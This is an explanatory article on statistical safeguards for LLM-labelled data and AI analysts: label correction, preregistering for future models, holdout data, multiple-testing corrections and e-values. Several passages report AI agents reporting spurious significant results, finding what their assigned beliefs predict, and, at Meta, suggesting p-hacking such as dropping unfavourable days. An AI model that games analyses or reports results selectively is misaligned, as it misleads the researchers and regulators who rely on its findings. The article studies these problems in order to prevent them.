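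Test results differ on how much machine labels add. In Baumann and colleagues' experiments, correction methods greatly reduced false positives, in one case to the intended 5%. But they also missed more of the real differences than an uncorrected mix of human and machine labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of about 10%. With 1,000 human labels and no machine labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model.

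Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, got better results from GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They asked the models for the probability of each category instead of a single label, and used the human-labelled texts to learn how to combine these probabilities with other information. The average error in the regression coefficients was 8% to 21% smaller than with human labels alone, and the 95% intervals contained the correct value 93% to 95% of the time. For all three models, the simpler correction, applied to single labels, did worse than human labels alone on the comments and protests. The benefit of machine labels therefore depends on how researchers use them, and a comparison with the human-only estimate is worth reporting.

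Uncorrected labels were sometimes closer to the truth than corrected ones. For the protest reports, Claude's uncorrected probabilities had an average error of 3.5 points, compared with 4.1 after correction and 5.2 for human labels alone. For the news sentences, correction reduced the error of Qwen's probabilities from 16.8 points to 11.3. Without hand-coded texts, a researcher can't tell whether correction would reduce the error or increase it.

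### When people disagree about the right label

These corrections treat the human label as the truth, but people often disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took tasks from 14 political science studies and labelled 100 texts per task themselves, using the same codebooks as 13 models. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, agreement between two people averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model had agreement with people of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, agreement averaged 0.28 between two people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between these models and people.

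The models also had more trouble with texts that people disagreed about. They matched the third person's label about 81% to 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and about 65% of the time when those two disagreed. Rewriting one vague codebook raised agreement between people from 0.27 to 0.64, so some apparent labelling errors come from unclear instructions.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence. For texts that remain ambiguous, they suggest calculating the result twice, once with all of them labelled negative and once with all labelled positive. If 20% of posts are clearly hateful and another 6% are ambiguous, the result is a range from 20% to 26%.

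This is a fair criticism of treating one person's label as the truth, but it doesn't make uncorrected machine labels safe. The people had no training or practice on the tasks, so they set a low standard. A model can also agree with people as often as they agree with one another and still make more errors in one group than in the other. Baumann and colleagues found no significant relation between how well people agreed on a task and how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions.

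*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that requires three or more imperfect sets of labels, from different people or models, instead of perfect labels. A mistake that all the labellers share would still be hard to detect.

### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Correction doesn't stop a researcher from trying many prompts and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. Ordinary preregistration, recording the analysis plan before seeing the results, works best when the data don't exist yet. When a language model does the labelling, the texts and the model are usually already available. A researcher can try fifty prompts in an afternoon, choose the one that gives the wanted result, and then preregister it as if it were a new plan.

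Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that nobody can use yet:

1. The researcher develops the prompt and analysis on current models.
2. The researcher preregisters the prompt, settings, statistical test and rules for unusable answers, along with precise criteria for which future models are eligible.
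3. When the first eligible model comes out, the researcher runs the analysis on it and reports the result.

They tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which they took to be none. The other was how often the second of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which was about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a result as hacked if it reached 3% for the reviews or 53% for the diaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when given them in batches of ten.

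A hack that worked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). The researchers also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok. Real effects that the researchers added to the diary data were about as easy to detect again with the next model as with the same one. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

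These success rates are weaker evidence than they look because the thresholds were low. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time, so a diary result could count as a hack by luck alone and then fail to repeat because it was luck. Of the 184 usable diary results, 24% reached 53%. A hack on one model carried over to the next 27% of the time, which is barely higher than that 24%. Only two of the 184 reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for significance at the 5% cut-off. The experiment shows that small shifts rarely persist, but it provides little evidence about prompts that produce a large bias.

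Nobody can search for a favourable prompt on a model that hasn't been released, so the argument for the protocol doesn't depend on those percentages. A researcher could still preregister many plans and publish only one. Registries try to prevent this by flagging near-duplicates and eventually making plans public. The protocol also can't remove a bias that the old and new models share. If both mislabel group B's slang as hate speech, the false difference between the groups will appear again with the new model, and only hand-coded posts from both groups will reveal it.

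## Where classical procedures remain necessary, and how they are combined with a model

Committing to an unreleased model works because it keeps the results from influencing the choice of analysis. The same principle applies when an AI agent searches a table for patterns. An analyst can restore a known error rate by fixing the test in advance, running it outside the agent, counting every comparison, and holding back some data until the end.

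### Fixing the test in advance

A useful preregistration names the main outcome, the test, the rows to exclude and the result that will count as support. In the template from *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), researchers also report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. The template separates confirmatory analyses, which test a stated hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which look for new hypotheses.

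Choosing the test first can also detect more real effects than searching first and correcting afterwards. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 99 trials of an employment programme that raised employment by 6.2 percentage points. A test chosen in advance detected the effect in 79% of them. An agent free to search reported a significant result every time, but in 12 trials the result was about an outcome the programme didn't affect. After correcting for the search, only 49% of the agent's results were still significant.

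The correction works by rerunning the agent on many smaller samples of the data. If the agent picks the same analysis more often when that analysis happens to give a low p-value, its choice depended on the results. The corrected p-value is:

p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀)

Here p is the reported p-value. The agent picks the analysis again with frequency a₁ in samples where its p-value is p or lower, and with frequency a₀ in the others. For example, GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes in the data on immigration and welfare and reported the clearest one, with a p-value of 0.0123. It made the same choice in 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 others:

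0.0123 × 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) = 0.030

The result is still significant, but the evidence is weaker than the agent reported. This method corrects the p-value itself, whereas the m-value compares a result with other analyses of the same data. In trials with no effect, the correction lowered Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5%. It took 640 reruns per analysis, and in 19 of 99 cases no rerun used the original analysis, so the method couldn't estimate a corrected p-value.

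The method requires no assumptions about why an agent prefers one analysis to another, which is useful because new models behave differently. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment that gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 again tended to find what their assigned beliefs predicted. No agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Luna reported a significant result that matched its belief. But Luna is also the model with the 98% false positive rate, so an agent that passes one test of bias can still produce unreliable p-values.

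### Keeping the holdout data out of reach

An agent can't use the same data to find a pattern and then test it fairly, a mistake that *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026) calls "double-dipping". If new data aren't available, the analyst can split the existing data:

1. Before the agent starts, set aside a random half of the patients, keeping each patient's rows together, and store them where the agent can't open them.
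2. Let the agent explore the other half and propose one hypothesis and one test.
3. Record both, and have someone check that the test suits the data.
4. Run the test once on the holdout data, using a fixed script.

The agent can try a thousand specifications in the second step without raising the 5% false positive rate of the final test. However, testing on fewer patients lowers the detection rate. A test that would detect an effect 85% of the time with all the patients would detect it only about 56% of the time with half of them.

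Holdout data lose their value once the agent has seen the result. If it revises its hypothesis and tries again on the same patients, it is searching the holdout data too. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that special methods allow some reuse by limiting how much information each test releases. A simpler approach is to enforce single use. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of AI models of fluids, software kept the sealed data for the later experiments locked unless the preregistration was on record and unchanged. A frozen script then opened each set once.

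Putting the holdout file out of an agent's reach is more reliable than telling the agent not to look at it. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a system in which a prewritten program loads the holdout data and runs the significance test, while the model's code receives only the exploration data. A separate sandbox hides the holdout file, so the model's code can't open it even with the correct path. The released system doesn't yet use this sandbox, and no sandbox can hide a public dataset that comes with a software library.

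### Correcting for several tests

Suppose fixed code compares two groups of patients on five outcomes and returns p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.018, 0.045 and 0.20. Four are below 0.05, but running five tests requires some correction.

Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction compares the p-values, in the same order, with 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 and 5/5 of 0.05. It accepts the result with the largest p-value that meets its cut-off, and all results with smaller p-values.

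| p-value | Holm cut-off | Significant | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.018 | 0.0167 | No | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.045 | 0.025 | No | 0.04 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | No | 0.05 | No |

Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false positive among the five tests to at most 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false, to 5% if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Holm's therefore suits claims where a single mistake would be serious, such as the benefits of a drug, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a long list of genes that a laboratory will test again.

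Both take one line in R:

```r
p <- c(0.004, 0.011, 0.018, 0.045, 0.20)
p.adjust(p, method = "holm")
p.adjust(p, method = "BH")
```

The list has to include every test the agent ran. If the agent had run 25 tests and reported only these five, Holm's first cut-off should have been 0.05/25 = 0.002, and none of the results would be significant. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, a typical system does not record the comparisons it discarded.

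An agent that keeps producing hypotheses never has a complete list of them, so Sargsyan's system uses a method called LORD, which keeps a running allowance for error. Each test uses up part of the allowance, and each discovery adds to it. In one example, the second hypothesis had a p-value of 0.048, but the cut-off was 0.0025, so the system did not count it as a discovery. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, testing each one at the 5% level gave a false discovery rate of 41%, compared with about 1% for the system. The target was 5%, so the method was stricter than necessary, which usually means missing some real effects.

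### Evidence that allows repeated looks

An ordinary p-value also assumes that the analyst decided in advance when to stop collecting data. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) simulated an AI analyst that decides whether to launch product features after experiments of up to 14 days. In one run, a proposed version that checked the data every day had a false positive rate of 17%.

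E-values measure evidence in a way that lets the analyst check the results repeatedly. They work like winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis. The analyst starts with £1 and places bets that make no profit on average if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value of 20 means that the £1 has grown to £20. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the analyst checks. An analyst who wants a 5% false positive rate can therefore stop and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the e-value reaches 20.

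Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built e-values into a system called POPPER. One agent proposes a test after seeing only column names and descriptions. Another agent writes and runs the code and returns a p-value. A fixed formula converts this into an e-value, and the system multiplies the e-values from successive tests. The published example fits this version of the formula:

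e = 0.5 / √p

The hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The first test gave a p-value of 1, which converts to an e-value of 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088, or an e-value of 5.3, for a running product of 2.7. The third test produced no result. The fourth gave a p-value of 0.00047, or an e-value of 23, which would bring the product to about 61. The published product is half that, 30.8, which is what it would be if the failed test had counted as a p-value of 1. Both figures are above 10, the cut-off for the 10% false positive rate the researchers had chosen.

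They measured false positives on data with shuffled columns:

| System | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 8% to 10% | 58% to 64% |
| With an ordinary method of combining p-values | 17% to 31% | 65% to 80% |
| Without the relevance check | 13% to 34% | 61% to 90% |
| With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% to 78% | About 84% |

*Ranges across three collections of hypotheses, or two for Haiku, with a 10% target. The other rows used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From Huang and colleagues.*

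The relevance check assesses whether each proposed test bears on the main hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that advertising raises sales, and the agent tests whether large shops advertise more than small ones. Large shops may advertise more even if advertising has no effect on sales, so a tiny p-value would add false evidence for the hypothesis. The results for Haiku also show that the formula can't correct for invalid tests. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians took almost ten times as long as POPPER and had similar error and detection rates, but the group was too small to rule out a real difference in accuracy.

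### Searching for many patterns

In November 2026, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied e-values to agents that search for many patterns at once (*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*). The agents looked for patterns in the output of other AI models, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the agents relied on their own judgement, about 40% to 95% of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the search method.

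The researchers then had the agents use half their queries to explore and half to test the patterns they found. They filtered the results with eBH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. With five candidate patterns and a 10% target, a single pattern needs an e-value of at least 50 to pass, but two can pass together if each has at least 25. This lowered the average false discovery rate to around the target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries.

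A new method, DISCO, avoided this loss by testing during the search and using the results to decide which patterns to pursue. On the text tasks, it found 7.1 true patterns per run on average, and almost none of its reported patterns were false. With the same number of queries, the best agent without error control found 4.0 true patterns, and 27% of the patterns it reported were false.

Nobody has a full list of the real patterns, so the researchers counted a pattern as true if it reappeared in 100 new queries. Error control also failed in some cases. On a task about images of left- and right-handed people, four of the five search methods still had false discovery rates of 17% to 29% after eBH, possibly because some hypotheses were too vague to test properly. These agents could also request new output whenever they needed it, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset such as a hospital's records.

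### When the analyst itself changes

A false positive rate measured on null data applies only to the version of the AI analyst that was tested, because a new prompt, tool or model can change the rate. Combining two sound tools can also raise it. In an example from Sun and colleagues, two tests each have a false positive rate near 5%, but using the second whenever the first finds nothing raises the rate to 5.9%.

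Their solution is to freeze each new version of an AI analyst, simulate fresh null data, and approve the version only if its false positive rate is clearly below the limit. They tested this on one analyst for product experiments and one for comparing drugs, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposing ten updates to each per run. Without checks, false positive rates reached 18.3% for product experiments and 9.8% for drug comparisons. With checks, the rates never exceeded 4.5%, and the analysts kept 96% and 82%, respectively, of the detection rate that an ideal choice of updates would have given.

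Testing every version on the same stored datasets was less reliable. In the drug example, it let a version above 5% through in four of 20 runs. The guarantee covers only the kinds of data that someone simulated, so a user with unusual data should still test the agent on shuffled copies of that data.

### Fixed code at Meta

Companies use A/B tests to compare two versions of a product by showing each to a random group of users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff with these tests. The model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, and fixed code calculates every number in a report's tables and figures. The software releases a formal report only if every section is complete and every table and figure links to the output it came from.

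Nearly half of all requests just fetch results, but the agent can also investigate problems. In one case it took ten minutes to find that a metric was counted twice on days when the experiment's versions changed. The agent was less reliable where the software couldn't enforce a format. When it drafted answers for a question-and-answer forum, the share of correct answers fell noticeably.

Correct arithmetic didn't prevent p-hacking. In some sessions, the agent suggested techniques such as removing days with unfavourable results. Some users asked for this kind of help. One asked whether any seven-day period was significant, and another asked for a valid reason to remove a date that prevented a significant result. Daley and colleagues don't report how many sessions were affected.

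Removing one day can be enough to bring a p-value below 0.05. Suppose a test runs for 14 days, each day's difference has a standard error of 1, and the average difference is 0.45. The p-value is 0.09. If the worst day had a difference of −1.5, leaving it out raises the average to 0.60 and lowers the p-value to 0.03. Fixed code would calculate both p-values correctly.

Meta now audits completed sessions for three practices: searching across metrics or time periods for significance, excluding data after seeing the results, and extending a running experiment after seeing its results. Staff may look anywhere when trying to find a fault, but they should base product launch decisions on the metrics, success criteria and duration they fixed before the experiment began.

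### The objection that people misuse classical methods too

One can fairly object that using a classical test doesn't make an analysis trustworthy, since researchers were p-hacking long before they had language models, and even people with advanced training misread p-values. A procedure limits errors only when the person or agent using it follows all of it.

When an analysis follows a fixed procedure, others can check it by comparing the outcomes, exclusions and number of tests in the plan with those in the code and the report. Even a good plan needs this check. In the study of eye patients, Claude's code included a variable that the plan excluded. If an agent only judges that a pattern looks real, others have no plan to compare with its work.

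A procedure chosen in advance can still be a bad one. A preregistered t-test that treats ten readings from each patient as if they came from ten different patients will produce too many false positives. Someone who understands how the data were produced should review the plan before the analysis starts.

### When a classical procedure is necessary

| Situation | What it requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
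| Weak signal | A test with a known false positive rate | Agents set their own standard of evidence, and telling them to use 5% can make them miss most real signals |
| Many candidate patterns | A correction that counts every test, or holdout data | The strongest of many candidates often looks significant by chance |
| Confirmatory or regulated claim | A preregistered test run by fixed code | Others must be able to check that nobody chose the test for its result |
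| Complex sample, such as a weighted survey or repeated measurements | A method that matches the sampling design | Ordinary formulas can give the wrong estimate or a standard error that is far too small |
| Causal question | An experiment, or a research design with stated assumptions | The same numbers can support opposite conclusions about cause |
| Exploration | A clear label that the findings are untested | A false lead costs little if someone tests it on new data before acting |
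| Drafting code | A person who reads, tests and saves the code | The code gives the same result each time, and mistakes in it can be found |
| Strong pattern that is cheap to check | A count, a plot or a simple test | Chance is an unlikely explanation, and a quick check can expose a data error |

*The first five situations call for classical procedures. The last three need less.*

One project can involve several of these situations. An agent might explore a survey, draft the code for a weighted regression and suggest possible confounders. Researchers would then use a fixed test on new data to decide whether to accept its finding. *When AI Does Science* (2025) divided the work this way. It took three claims about radiation biology from KOSMOS, an AI system that proposes scientific findings, and tested each as a hypothesis against a model of what chance would produce. If a language model has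 also labelled the data, researchers need a hand-coded sample to correct its errors.

### What regulators and statisticians ask for

Drug regulators set numerical rules for some decisions. To show that a new version of a medicine delivers its active substance like the original, a company usually has to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' average exposure in the body. As Sun and colleagues explain, the whole interval must lie between 0.80 and 1.25, though agencies allow wider limits for highly variable drugs. A ratio of 1.10 passes with an interval from 0.98 to 1.23 but fails with one from 0.96 to 1.27, even if an AI analyst considers the products similar.

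Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), proposes seven steps for showing that an AI model's output is credible for a particular use. According to a summary by DiMe, a digital medicine society, the amount of evidence required depends on how much the AI contributes relative to other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. By this standard, an AI analyst that provides the main evidence that a drug works needs much more testing than one that drafts code for a statistician. The agency's web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, describes the guidance as a draft.

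In January 2026, the European and American drug regulators jointly published ten principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence at any stage of a medicine's life (EMA, *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*, 2026). The principles include judging AI by its risk, following existing standards and stating clearly what the AI is for. Bleifer (2026) points out in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that they are not formal guidance for the industry, but they indicate what future guidance may contain.

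The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values predates AI analysts, but its advice on disclosure applies to them too. Keeping a full record should be easier for an agent than for a person, because the software running the agent can save every command and result automatically.
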